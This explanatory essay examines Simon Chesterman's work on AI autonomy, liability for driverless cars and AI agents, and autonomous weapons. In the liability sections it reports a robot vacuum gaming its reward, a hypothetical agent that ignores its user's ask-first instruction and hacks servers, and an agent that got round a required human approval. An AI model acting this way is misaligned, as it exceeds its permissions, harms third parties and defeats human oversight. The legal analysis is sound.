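# Simon Chesterman on AI autonomy, responsibility gaps and the decisions that must stay with humans

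## Chesterman's argument that AI autonomy is three problems

Simon Chesterman is a legal scholar who writes on international law and the regulation of artificial intelligence. NUS Law's profile page, *Simon Chesterman*, lists him as David Marshall Professor of Law and Vice Provost at the National University of Singapore, and AI governance and policy lead at the university's AI institute. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Autonomy* (2020), he argued that people use the word "autonomy" for three separate legal problems. Driverless vehicles pose the practical problem of managing risk. Autonomous weapons pose the moral problem of whether a machine may take certain decisions at all. When public authorities hand decisions to algorithms, the problem is legitimacy, meaning whether people have reason to accept decisions made this way. Chapter 2 of his book *We, the Robots?* (2021) builds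 on the article, and chapter 4 covers the tools the law uses to assign responsibility, such as negligence, product liability and insurance.

### The crash in Tempe

Chesterman begins with a road accident. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving car. Chesterman's working paper of September 2019 relies on preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. According to those findings, the software classified Herzberg as an unknown object, then a vehicle, then a bicycle. It determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed to brake hard, but Uber had disabled emergency braking to prevent erratic driving. The NTSB's final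 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), followed two months after the working paper and corrects several details. For example, Chesterman writes that Herzberg died after an ambulance had taken her to hospital, but she died at the scene.

The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds the label changed repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". It was never "pedestrian", because Uber hadn't designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object that was either standing still or travelling along the next lane. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, slightly later than Chesterman's figure.

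The "disabled" braking involved two separate systems. When Uber's own system detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second in case of a false alarm, without warning the human operator. After that second, it would brake to its permitted maximum only if this could still prevent the collision. It could not, so 0.2 seconds before impact the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its standard braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

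Uber relied on a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to catch such failures. She was streaming a television show on her phone. NTSB investigators found that she looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and that she looked up about one second before impact. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The board named her inattention as the probable cause, but also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators, Arizona's thin oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing while under the influence of drugs. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

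Chesterman asks whether Uber, the driver, the company that made the software, the car itself, or no one should answer for the death. He observes that most people think it would be wrong to hold no one responsible, but they hesitate over how to divide the fault among the others. To him, this hesitation suggests that we need to be clearer about how to determine responsibility, and he expects that need to grow as autonomous systems become more capable and more common.

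### Levels, loops and the meaning of autonomy

Chesterman first separates automated functions from autonomous operation. Cruise control is automated because it holds the speed while the driver stays in active control. An autonomous vehicle can make decisions without input from a driver, and may not have a driver. The car industry describes the range between the two with a six-step scale that the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) first published in 2014.

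For decisions in general, writers more often use the metaphor of a loop. A human in the loop makes each decision, with suggestions from the machine. A human over the loop supervises and can step in. When the human is out of the loop, the process runs with little or no intervention. Chesterman maps one scale onto the other as follows.

| SAE level | Division of work | Loop position |
|---|---|---|
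| 0 | The human does all the driving | Human decides without machine support |
| 1 | The system assists, for example by holding speed | In the loop |
| 2 | The system steers, accelerates and brakes; the human watches the road throughout | In the loop |
| 3 | The system drives and watches the road; the human must respond if it asks for help | Over the loop |
| 4 | As level 3, but the system can stop the car itself if the human does not respond | Over the loop |
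| 5 | The system needs no human | Out of the loop |

The important step for liability is from level 2 to level 3, where the machine takes over watching the road. The Tempe car is hard to place on either side of that step. Chesterman says it was in theory level 2, with a driver who behaved as though it were level 3. The NTSB report describes the system as intended for level 4, since Uber was building it to do all the driving along a mapped route. Chesterman seems to classify the car by what Uber asked of the driver, while the investigators seem to use what Uber wanted the machine to do. His mapping then doesn't fit Vasquez well. Level 2 would put her in the loop, making the decisions herself, but her job was to watch and intervene if something went wrong, which would put her over the loop.

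After reviewing research from aviation, shipping and industry, the NTSB investigators concluded that people monitor automated systems very poorly and become more complacent the less often a system fails. Chesterman argues that a backup driver may therefore satisfy a legal requirement that every car have a driver while providing little of the control a driver is assumed to have. Several carmakers had announced plans to skip level 3 for this reason.

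"Autonomy" joins the Greek words for self and law, and it first described political communities that made their own laws. Kant applied it to persons, who as rational beings make the moral law for themselves. In a looser modern sense, autonomous people act on their own desires and values. Chesterman argues that none of these senses fits a machine, because AI systems have no desires or values in any meaningful sense and are not rational as Kant understood the term. People who call such a system autonomous usually mean that it takes decisions "without further input from a human".

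The word "further" matters here because humans have already given input by designing the system, training it and choosing to use it. Autonomy in this sense results from someone's choice to leave later decisions to the machine, and is not an inner quality of the machine itself. Chesterman therefore asks whether humans should transfer a given authority, how they should do so, and with what safeguards. Legislators can address these questions without first settling whether machines think.

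Chesterman's definition does not quite match his usage elsewhere. A program that applies fixed, human-written rules to benefit claims needs no further input, so it meets the definition, yet he says it would not normally count as truly autonomous. In that passage he is concerned with tools whose conclusions cannot be traced directly to a human author. The definition seems the better test for his purposes, because an official who leaves claims to a rule-following program has also stopped deciding them.

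### The responsibility gap

Philosophers call the possibility that nobody should answer for a death like Herzberg's a responsibility gap. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn will cause harms for which no one can justly be held responsible. He starts from the premise that we may hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the maker hands control to the user through the operating manual, which specifies what the device will do. The user then answers for the results of normal operation, and the maker answers for defects. In Matthias's example, if a candle's owner burns the house down while using it properly, the owner is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

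Learning upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, records how hard the crossing was, and uses those records to judge new terrain. It drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle acted on experience gathered on Mars, which was not part of the original program.

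Matthias thinks better checks before delivery cannot solve the problem. Nobody can look inside a neural network to see what it has stored or what is missing, and some machines must go on learning in use. His example is a lift system in an office tower, which has to adapt when a week-long conference changes the traffic between floors. Such a system learns by trial and error, so it cannot work without making some errors, and these do not count as product flaws. Nobody therefore has enough control over a growing class of machine actions to be held responsible for them. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face the responsibility gap.

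Matthias's argument is stronger on blame than on compensation. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, but the control condition belongs more naturally to moral responsibility. The law often makes people pay for harm without proof of fault, and Matthias mentions insurance and taxation as ways societies spread the cost of accidents. He also concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling an adaptive lift without a proper warning of its dangers. This brings him close to Chesterman's view that even if nobody controlled the particular act, somebody decided to hand the task to a machine, and we can ask whether that decision was proper.

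### Three concerns and three kinds of reasoning

Chesterman thinks the grounds for such a decision depend on the kind of task. For driverless vehicles, he relies on cost-benefit analysis. Hardly anyone disputes the aim of reducing harm on the roads, so the task is to amend rules that presume a driver. He cites an estimate of 1.35 million road deaths a year and attributes the vast majority to driver error, which is the case for letting machines drive once they do it better. His evidence about driver error is weaker than it looks. It comes from a US survey of crashes between 2005 and 2007, which assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94 percent of cases, but the critical reason is only the last event in the chain that leads to a crash. By that measure, the Tempe collision might be attributed to Vasquez alone, although investigators also found causes in Uber's management and Arizona's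 oversight.

Autonomous weapons call for reasoning from duty, in which some acts are wrong regardless of the good they do. If driverless cars killed fewer people than human drivers do, that would answer most of the objections to them. But many opponents of autonomous weapons would still object to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers, because no human would have decided to kill.

Official decisions raise a problem of political theory, because the state's authority depends on how it decides as well as what it decides. In Chesterman's example, a private company may hire a man because his name is Jared, but his name should not affect his government benefits. In some cases, the person affected should also be able to complain to another human being.

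The three problems overlap in practice. Chesterman doubts automated official decisions because they risk treating people purely as means and not as ends. This idea comes from Kant and belongs to the duty-based reasoning that Chesterman associates with weapons. Driverless cars also raise moral puzzles about whom to hit in an unavoidable crash, though he finds these too simple, since real accidents rarely offer exactly two outcomes. In the article he introduces the three as discrete challenges, but in *We, the Robots?* he prefers to call them lenses. The later term fits better, since a regulator can look at one machine through several lenses.

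John Zerilli's *Book Review* (2022) in the Sydney Law Review complained about this untidiness. He admired the book's range but found that it "lacks a satisfying, cohesive theoretical vision". One of his examples is facial recognition, which some jurisdictions have banned. Chesterman discusses the ban under legitimacy, where the remedy is supposed to be due process, although an outright ban looks more like a moral red line.

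Chesterman partly anticipated this complaint. He writes at the end of the article that he aims only to show how much the word "autonomy" conceals, not to reconcile the three discussions. This seems a fair defence up to a point, since a classification can be useful without a single theory behind it, and his three discussions do share a question about the transfer of authority. But the classification gives a regulator little help when the lenses conflict. If a weapon would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, cost-benefit reasoning favours it, but duty may forbid it. As Zerilli reads him, Chesterman puts human accountability first in that case, but that ranking does not settle what a regulator should do in other cases.

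Chesterman confines both the article and the book to "narrow" AI, meaning systems that perform specific tasks humans usually do, and sets aside general AI that could match humans at any intellectual task. His cases fit this limit well, since each machine has one job. Agentic AI, which carries out long tasks with little supervision, fits it less well. It meets his definition of autonomy, because a person gives one instruction and the system takes many decisions without further input. But if the same system can do many kinds of work, it is harder to say beforehand which of the three concerns will apply.

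In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, published in the Straits Times in July 2026, Chesterman and the computer scientist Wendy Hall cite the rise of agentic AI as one reason for wanting an international AI agency, an idea Chesterman had already explored in the book. Chesterman and Hall (2026) do not use or revise the three-part scheme. Their main concern is the transfer of power from states to private companies, whereas the article dealt with transfers from humans to machines. They also warn that AI capabilities are advancing faster than courts can assign responsibility. This is gloomier than Chesterman's 2019 view that existing civil law could largely accommodate autonomous vehicles, though the 2026 warning covers AI in general.

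## Whether existing law can assign responsibility for harm

Chesterman thinks civil law, which decides who compensates an injured person, can handle driverless vehicles with modest amendments. He does not think the same is true of criminal law, because most traffic offences apply to a human driver.

### Who pays

For civil claims, Chesterman relies on negligence, product liability and compulsory insurance. A driver who runs over someone's foot through negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, owes them compensation. If a defective petrol tank explodes and injures the foot, the manufacturer may owe the compensation instead. As software takes over the driving, the legal duties of the person in the driver's seat shrink, and more claims are made against the manufacturer. The cost then moves from drivers' insurance premiums to manufacturers' liability insurance, and back to drivers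 through the price of cars.

Chesterman regards most of the remaining difficulties as practical. Legally, a hacker who causes a crash is much like a stranger who cuts the brake cables. An owner who disables the car's speed limits can bear part of the blame, as careless claimants already do. Complaints about design are harder because an American claimant must show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the risk. He concedes that this test has caused trouble with new technology but thinks courts can manage. Some lawyers would prefer strict liability, which needs no proof of fault. Another option is to expand no-fault accident schemes like those in New Zealand, Sweden and a dozen US states. Britain extended insurance through its Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which requires cover for self-driving cars, protecting the person in the driver's seat as well as other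 victims.

### Whom to punish

Criminal law assigns blame in order to deter and punish, so it cannot simply hold liable whoever is best placed to pay. Traffic law makes drivers responsible for their speed, their fitness to drive, the car's roadworthiness and sometimes their passengers' seatbelts. If police applied these rules to a driverless car, they might punish a blameless passenger. A rule against leaving a vehicle unattended would make driverless taxis inherently illegal.

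Chesterman compares several ways US states had tried by 2019 to assign responsibility for automated vehicles. Arizona and California still looked for a human, either in the car or supervising it remotely. Georgia defined the operator as the person who "causes" the car to move. Chesterman likens this to the British Law Commission's proposed "user-in-charge", a person who might have to take over in specified circumstances. He says Texas puts the burden on the vehicle's owner, although the statute he quotes names the owner of the automated driving system, which could be a different company. Tennessee went furthest and defined the system itself as the driver, but Chesterman found no sign that anyone had used this definition to impose liability or punishment.

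Suppose a car misjudges a pedestrian's speed at a crossing and breaks her leg. On Chesterman's account, the result depends on the SAE level.

| SAE level | Who pays | Whom the state can punish |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, through insurance, for failing to watch the road; the manufacturer too if a defect contributed | The driver, for careless driving |
| 4 | Mainly the manufacturer, because the person in the seat now owes less care | Where the law still presumes a driver, an occupant who may have done nothing wrong; elsewhere, whomever the statute names |
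| 5 | The manufacturer, with the vehicle's insurer covering the victim where the law requires it | In Georgia, whoever set the car moving; in Texas, the system's owner; under a rule that needs a human driver, perhaps nobody |

Chesterman expects punishment for traffic violations to lose much of its moral character. Australia's National Transport Commission had suggested improvement notices and enforceable promises to fix a fault, and in serious cases a regulator could withdraw the system's permission to drive. Violations would become "errors to be debugged". This approach works for a car that misreads a stop sign, because fining a passenger would correct nothing and a software update might correct the whole fleet. It works much less well for a company that knew of the fault and kept its cars on the road. Chesterman keeps ordinary penalties for people and companies whose wrongdoing amounts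 to a crime. The gap he identifies is therefore narrower than his verdict suggests, because it affects offences that only a driver can commit but not general offences such as negligent homicide.

### Verdicts and statutes since 2018

Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the Tempe crash, for an undisclosed sum. Chesterman reads the settlement as an implicit recognition of liability. That may be too strong, since companies often settle to avoid a ruling. Herzberg's family later sued the city of Tempe and the state of Arizona for negligence.

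An Arizona county prosecutor concluded in March 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Prosecutors in another county charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. She was the only person criminally punished, although crash investigators had also criticised Uber's management. Without a safety driver in the car, prosecutors might have had nobody to charge.

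Vasquez's lapse was an extreme case of the complacency that makes backup drivers unreliable. Legislators have often required constant attention from them anyway. Germany's 2017 amendments allowed automation at roughly level 3 but required drivers to remain mentally alert, and China's 2018 testing rules made backup drivers personally liable for traffic violations. Such a duty gives drivers a reason to stay off their phones, but it cannot make a bored person reliably attentive. It may also let a company shift the blame to its employee for a foreseeable weakness.

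In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami hearing *Benavides v Tesla* assigned 67 percent of the fault for a fatal crash to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system, in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla's share of the compensation came to about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

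The verdict supports Chesterman's view that ordinary civil law can hold a manufacturer liable, even at a level of automation where the driver must watch the road. It also complicates his division between civil and criminal law. Punitive damages exist to punish and deter, so American civil law can serve some of the purposes he assigns to criminal law. But the verdict came six years after the crash, and claimants with smaller injuries may not find it worthwhile to fight a manufacturer for so long.

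California has since changed how police can respond to traffic violations by driverless cars. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver. Under a 2024 state law that took effect in July 2026, officers can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The notice serves as a report to the regulator that controls the company's permit, not as a conventional traffic fine. This is close to the debugging approach that Chesterman predicted.

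Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by protecting the user-in-charge from prosecution for the way the car drives itself and making a company responsible for each authorised self-driving system. The user keeps other duties, such as insuring the car. Regulators can fine the company, order changes or withdraw the authorisation. The company commits a crime if it hides or falsifies safety information, and senior managers can also be liable. The government plans to bring the full scheme into operation in the second half of 2027, so no court has yet tested it.

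Chesterman was right that criminal law could not keep assuming that every vehicle has a driver. Legislators have closed much of the responsibility gap by naming a responsible company, so the gap looks more like a product of outdated drafting than a basic limit of law.

### Zerilli's objection

Chesterman is more worried about civil law in the book than he was in the article. According to Zerilli's review, Chesterman predicts "accountability gaps" in chapter 4 because AI systems act quickly, independently and in ways that are hard to inspect. His examples are a child hit by an unidentified drone and a child killed in error by an autonomous weapon. He also asks whether an AI system's behaviour might count as a new intervening act, which would break the legal link between a defendant's conduct and the harm. Zerilli complains that Chesterman leaves this question open.

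Zerilli compares the drone to a car in a hit-and-run accident without witnesses, where the law assigns responsibility but nobody knows who the driver was. He seems right about this example, because the gap would disappear if the owner turned up the next day. The remedy is therefore better identification, such as a drone register, rather than a new theory of responsibility.

Zerilli replies that a court can almost always hold somebody liable for harm done by the weapon if anyone in the chain of events was at fault. A person who carelessly creates a danger remains liable even when someone else's foreseeable act completes the harm. Zerilli sees no reason to treat the defendant more leniently when a machine that the defendant built for profit completes it instead.

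Zerilli illustrates this with a robot vacuum cleaner. Its programmer wants it to avoid furniture and rewards it for keeping its front sensors away from objects. The machine learns to drive backwards. It collects its full reward while bumping into furniture, because it has no sensors at the back. Nobody programmed this behaviour, but he thinks it is the kind of failure a manufacturer should foresee.

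This is a good answer to Matthias, who argued that nobody can control what a learning machine will do. Negligence law requires reasonable care against foreseeable harm, which is less than control over each act. But the vacuum cleaner is an easy example, because it has one maker and one task, and bumping into furniture is the harm its programmer was trying to prevent. The dispute is about harder cases, in which a machine causes a kind of harm that no one had reason to expect. The weapon example supports Zerilli on compensation for an ordinary targeting error but gives Chesterman more support on punishment, and Zerilli accepts that Chesterman's argument is stronger when it comes to prosecuting war crimes.

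Chesterman and Zerilli disagree less than their exchange suggests. Zerilli notes that elsewhere in the book Chesterman expects current civil law to cover the majority, "perhaps the vast majority", of private-sector AI activity. Zerilli expects some amendments, such as one that would let software count as a product under British consumer law. He also points out that some claimants do not deserve to win. The law already leaves many losses with the victim when nobody was at fault, and such a loss is not obviously a failure of law just because it involved AI.

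PPC Land (2026) reports that in July 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales identified scenarios that might leave no person or company liable for harm caused by an autonomous system. A year later, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which issues legal statements on new technology, found that English law can largely deal with such harm without a special liability regime, a position closer to Zerilli's. These findings are compatible, since a legal system can handle most cases and still leave a few in which no one is liable.

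The taskforce's final statement also covers non-delegable duties in more detail, as Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains. These duties stay with their holder even when someone or something else does the work. Zerilli lists them among the doctrines that would prevent gaps. In *Responsibility*, the book's fourth chapter, Chesterman (2021) similarly draws on limits to outsourcing as a way to stop people avoiding responsibility. He also considers insurance more important, and less studied, than special rules on product liability or causation.

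The European Union has concentrated on the problem of proof. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Software counts as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it is defective. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely. This is the sort of incremental change Zerilli had in mind. It also shows that European legislators thought existing rules gave too little help to victims who had valid claims but could not prove them.

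### What a trading program knows

Some legal rules depend on what a party knew, and these rules are harder to apply to a machine. Chesterman's example is *B2C2 v Quoine*, a dispute over automated cryptocurrency trading. He describes seven trades at about 250 times the market rate, but the Singapore Court of Appeal counted 13 in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a trading platform and supplied most of its standing offers through its own software. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the software, so the software stopped placing new offers. Six days later the platform had so few offers left that it wrongly calculated that two traders could not repay the ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2's program was offering ether at a preset price of 10 bitcoin, when the market rate was about 0.04, because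 it had found too few market prices. B2C2 received roughly 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers had made a mistake. This defence depends on what the other side knew, or in some cases should have known, but no human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The trial judge therefore examined the state of mind of the programmer, Maxime Boonen, who had written the preset price into the code long before the trades. (A footnote in Chesterman's paper wrongly identifies the programmer as a Mr Tseung, who co-founded one of the traders on the losing side.) The judge found that Boonen had wanted to keep the program running and had not set out to exploit anyone's error, so the contracts stood.

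The appeal was decided in February 2020, after Chesterman's working paper. A majority upheld the ruling on breach of contract but reversed a separate finding that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust. The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept his price, and whether he meant to profit from this. They also considered anything he learned between writing the code and the trades. They refused to consider what human traders would have agreed face to face, because both sides had chosen to contract through algorithms.

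Jonathan Mance dissented. He thought the court should ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded on seeing these trades. B2C2's own staff had shown what that was the next morning, when they emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". He wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have let Quoine undo the trades, since it could do so without harming B2C2 or anyone else.

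Mance's test seems easier to extend to machines that learn. Both programs in the case were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the programmer's intentions were a reasonable guide to what the software would do. The programmer of a learning system may never have considered the situation it faces. The trial judge had left room for the law to develop if a computer could one day be said to have "a mind of its own". In Chesterman's view, existing law produced an odd but workable result in this case. It leaves no responsibility gap in the usual sense, because the loss fell on the company whose oversight had led to the problem.

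### Software that acts for its user

AI agents are a harder test of whether existing law can assign responsibility. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), records the views of more than 20 lawyers and other specialists from government, universities, law firms and companies including OpenAI and Google. Chesterman was a member of the group, so the paper is not an independent check on his conclusion. It does not attribute opinions to individual members.

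Most of the group thought contract and negligence law could handle many cases, which is close to Chesterman's view of cars. The group then considered a difficult case. Alice asks her personal assistant agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight. The agent needs her details from a cloud provider whose service is down for maintenance. Alice has told the agent to ask before taking any high-impact action, but it reasons that she is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks the provider's servers. The provider loses money, and the agent accidentally exposes other customers' data, which leads to identity theft.

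A negligence claim could fail at several points. The company that supplied the agent may not have a close enough relationship with the victims to owe them a duty of care. The model developer, the supplier and Alice may all have taken reasonable precautions. And hacking a server may be too remote from booking a class for anyone to be liable for the loss.

The group's discussion of remoteness came close to the main disagreement between Chesterman and Zerilli. The law generally requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, but not the manner in which it happens. If a trading agent loses money by stealing from other accounts, its owner may still be liable, because financial loss was foreseeable even if theft was not. This rule supports Zerilli. Some members went further and argued that everyone now knows agents behave unpredictably, so the unpredictability is itself foreseeable. Others doubted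 that this would be enough without a defined type of harm. The group accepted that nobody might be liable if a general-purpose agent caused an unforeseeable type of harm, which would be the gap Chesterman predicted.

The group also disagreed about strict liability. Strict liability would spare victims from having to trace a fault through several companies, but it could expose those companies to unlimited claims and treat careful developers no better than careless ones. Singapore's current product liability rules do not cover losses from AI. Even the EU directive would help little in Alice's case, because it compensates only individuals, not companies, and excludes purely financial loss.

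interface, a European policy think tank, proposes to borrow from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and shift responsibility to developers as agents gain autonomy and users lose control. The comparison is useful but incomplete. The Act works by naming one responsible company for each vehicle, whereas an agent may combine a model, tools and instructions from different sources. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and enforcement, will work on software that makes uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. The Singapore group had a similar worry about human approval. One member described an agent that needed the head of engineering to approve a software fix. He was off work in another time zone, so it found a way around the requirement.

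Chesterman's conclusion about civil law therefore applies best to agents with a narrow job and an identifiable supplier. It has less support for general-purpose agents, because his confidence about cars rests partly on compulsory insurance, which can pay the victim while companies argue about fault. Alice's agent has no such cover, and the Singapore group left insurance for later study.

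## Whether a machine may decide to kill

The main objection to autonomous weapons is that a machine should not decide to kill someone, and neither compensation nor a better safety record would answer it. The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes international humanitarian law (the law that governs conduct in war), also focuses on how a weapon selects and attacks targets rather than whether it can steer itself.

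Some weapons have met this definition for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, first deployed in the 1970s, automatically detects and destroys missiles and aircraft that come close to a ship. Chesterman notes that such defensive systems cause less concern. The dispute is mostly about weapons that search for targets, especially people.

### The case for a ban

The campaign group Human Rights Watch wants a treaty on machines that can decide to kill. Its report *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues that a machine would miss the small cues in behaviour that help a soldier or police officer judge whether someone is dangerous, so its killings would be arbitrary. The machine would also reduce people to data points such as weight or heat, which the group says violates human dignity. Better technology might make the killings less arbitrary, though the group doubts it. The group argues that technology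 could not remove the violation of dignity, because a machine is not alive and cannot understand what a life is worth.

The proposed treaty would ban only autonomous weapons that target people and those that operate without meaningful human control, and would regulate the rest. According to Human Rights Watch, meaningful human control over the use of force could mean that the system behaves predictably and that its operators understand it, can intervene, and limit where, for how long and against what it operates. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has also campaigned for a treaty. In 2018 he called the prospect of machines making life-and-death decisions "morally repugnant".

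The philosopher Robert Sparrow has made two arguments against these weapons. The first, from 2007, applies Matthias's responsibility gap to war. Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, sets it out before rejecting it. Sparrow argues that a war can be just only if someone answers for serious wrongs, such as the killing of civilians or surrendering soldiers. But if an autonomous weapon kills them, the commander can say that superiors supplied the weapon and ordered its use. The designers can say that the customer wanted a machine that chooses its own targets. Blaming the machine makes no sense. If nobody is responsible, armies should not use the weapon.

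Müller replies that people accept such gaps elsewhere. Engineers must take due care when they build a bridge, but if an unexpectedly strong earthquake destroys it, we call the deaths accidental. Regulators approve drugs knowing that a few patients will suffer serious side effects. This is a good reply for genuine accidents, but the comparison with drugs is weaker because patients can expect to benefit from a drug, while civilians in a war zone may get nothing from the attack that endangers them.

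By 2016 Sparrow himself suspected that the responsibility argument needed a richer kind of autonomy than many planned weapons would have. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) relies instead on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that we must treat people as persons whatever we do to them, even in war. When a machine picks the target, nobody has considered the person who dies. Sparrow sees a difficulty with this, because the robot may be only a tool of the officer who launches it, and an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away doesn't know who will die either.

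Sparrow's fallback argument is that sending a robot to kill people expresses contempt for them, much as mutilating a corpse does even though the dead feel nothing. He admits that what counts as contempt depends partly on convention, and supports his view with a survey that found strong public hostility to such robots. The argument could therefore weaken if people get used to the weapons, but Sparrow still thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty.

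### The case that machines could fight more lawfully

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who has worked on these systems, argues that robots may come to obey the laws of war better than people do. As Sparrow summarises his case, a robot can take more risks to confirm a target, because it has no life to protect. It does not panic or seek revenge, and it may have better sensors and combine information faster. Arkin compares robots with how soldiers actually behave, and cites evidence of poor conduct by US troops in Iraq. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman also think machines could avoid some human failings. They prefer to regulate the weapons through the existing laws of war, and argue that a ban would not work.

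Sparrow replies that the task is harder than Arkin allows. A robot hunting armed men must distinguish a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. It must also account for civilian men in some places carrying guns as a matter of honour, and recognise that an unconscious, wounded soldier is not a legitimate target, even though he may look like a soldier lying in ambush. Before attacking, it must weigh the likely civilian deaths against the military advantage. Computer vision has improved greatly since 2016, so mistaking an umbrella for a rifle is now less of a worry than misjudging a wounded soldier.

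Arkin suggests that a human operator could monitor the robot's ethical reasoning and step in before it does something wrong. Other writers would have the robot wait for human instructions whenever it meets a case it cannot resolve. Sparrow answers that relying on a human would deprive these weapons of much of their speed and their ability to work without a communication link, and that a machine with unreliable ethical judgement will also be unreliable at spotting doubtful cases. He does agree with Arkin that robots might do better than humans against submarines, aircraft and tanks, because these are easier to recognise than human combatants and often operate where there are few civilians.

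### The arguments Chesterman rejects

Chesterman thinks most of the arguments for a ban fail. He considers one of the weaker ones to be that a computer should not make life-and-death decisions because it could face an infinite number of scenarios. This objection is about whether programmers can write rules for every situation in advance, but an AI system might respond well to a situation nobody had foreseen.

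Another argument, made by some campaigners, is that the Martens Clause already outlaws autonomous weapons because they offend humanity and public conscience. Under the clause, where no treaty rule covers a case in war, people remain protected by principles of international law that come from established custom, the "laws of humanity" and the "requirements of the public conscience". The clause is named after the Russian delegate who introduced it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, and a version of it now appears in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions.

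Chesterman replies that the clause is a tool for interpreting uncertain law. It confirms that humanitarian law applies to new weapons but does not by itself make a weapon unlawful. The International Court of Justice used the clause similarly in 1996, when the court found that humanitarian law applied to nuclear weapons even though no treaty specifically said so. Chesterman seems right about current law. Public revulsion could still be a good reason to negotiate a new treaty, which is how Sparrow uses it.

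Chesterman also rejects the claim that autonomous weapons can never tell civilians from fighters. If the claim were true, these weapons would probably fail the legal reviews that the Protocol requires for new weapons, since the law forbids inherently indiscriminate weapons. He sees the problem as one of sensors and analysis, perhaps comparable to a driverless car's difficulties with pedestrians. The comparison is too generous, because pedestrians rarely disguise themselves while fighters often hide among civilians. But the claim that the weapons can never make the distinction is very strong, and even Sparrow rejects it for combat at sea or in the air.

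### The argument he keeps

Chesterman's remaining argument is that, however capable the machine, a human must face the moral choice to kill and answer for it afterwards. In *We, the Robots?* he writes that some life-and-death decisions "require that a human soul grapple with them". He considers the objection that modern war is already remote, since a drone operator can go home for dinner after a strike. He replies that the operator is physically absent from the battlefield, but handing the decision to an algorithm would make the operator psychologically absent too.

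This combines two separate requirements, since a commander might answer for a death without having thought about it, and a soldier might agonise over a killing but never face a court. Chesterman's own definition also treats autonomy as the result of a human choice to leave later decisions to a machine. The officer who launches the weapon has therefore made such a choice, and Chesterman needs to explain why it is not enough.

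The answer probably depends on how much the officer knows at launch. Müller describes a commander who releases a weapon over an area of ocean where there is good reason to expect only enemy warships. That commander has plausibly faced the decision to kill. An officer who sends a drone to spend a week looking for armed men in a city has faced it much less, because the officer cannot know whom the drone will find or what they will be doing.

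The same question arises for meaningful human control, which Chesterman says may be inconsistent with a truly autonomous weapon. He is right if a human must approve each attack, but a weapon can be both autonomous and under control if it is enough to set limits on area, time and target beforehand. In 2019 he thought states might at most agree to ban weapons whose missions nobody could abort once begun. Such a ban would allow most of the weapons that worry Human Rights Watch.

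### What mercenaries can teach

Chesterman looks for a model in the regulation of private fighters. People distrust them, he says, because decisions to use lethal force should be open to legal, political and moral accountability, which a hired soldier may escape. This distrust is fairly modern. The papacy first hired its Swiss guards in 1502, and mercenaries fell out of favour only in the nineteenth century, after the musket had made it easier to train large armies of citizens.

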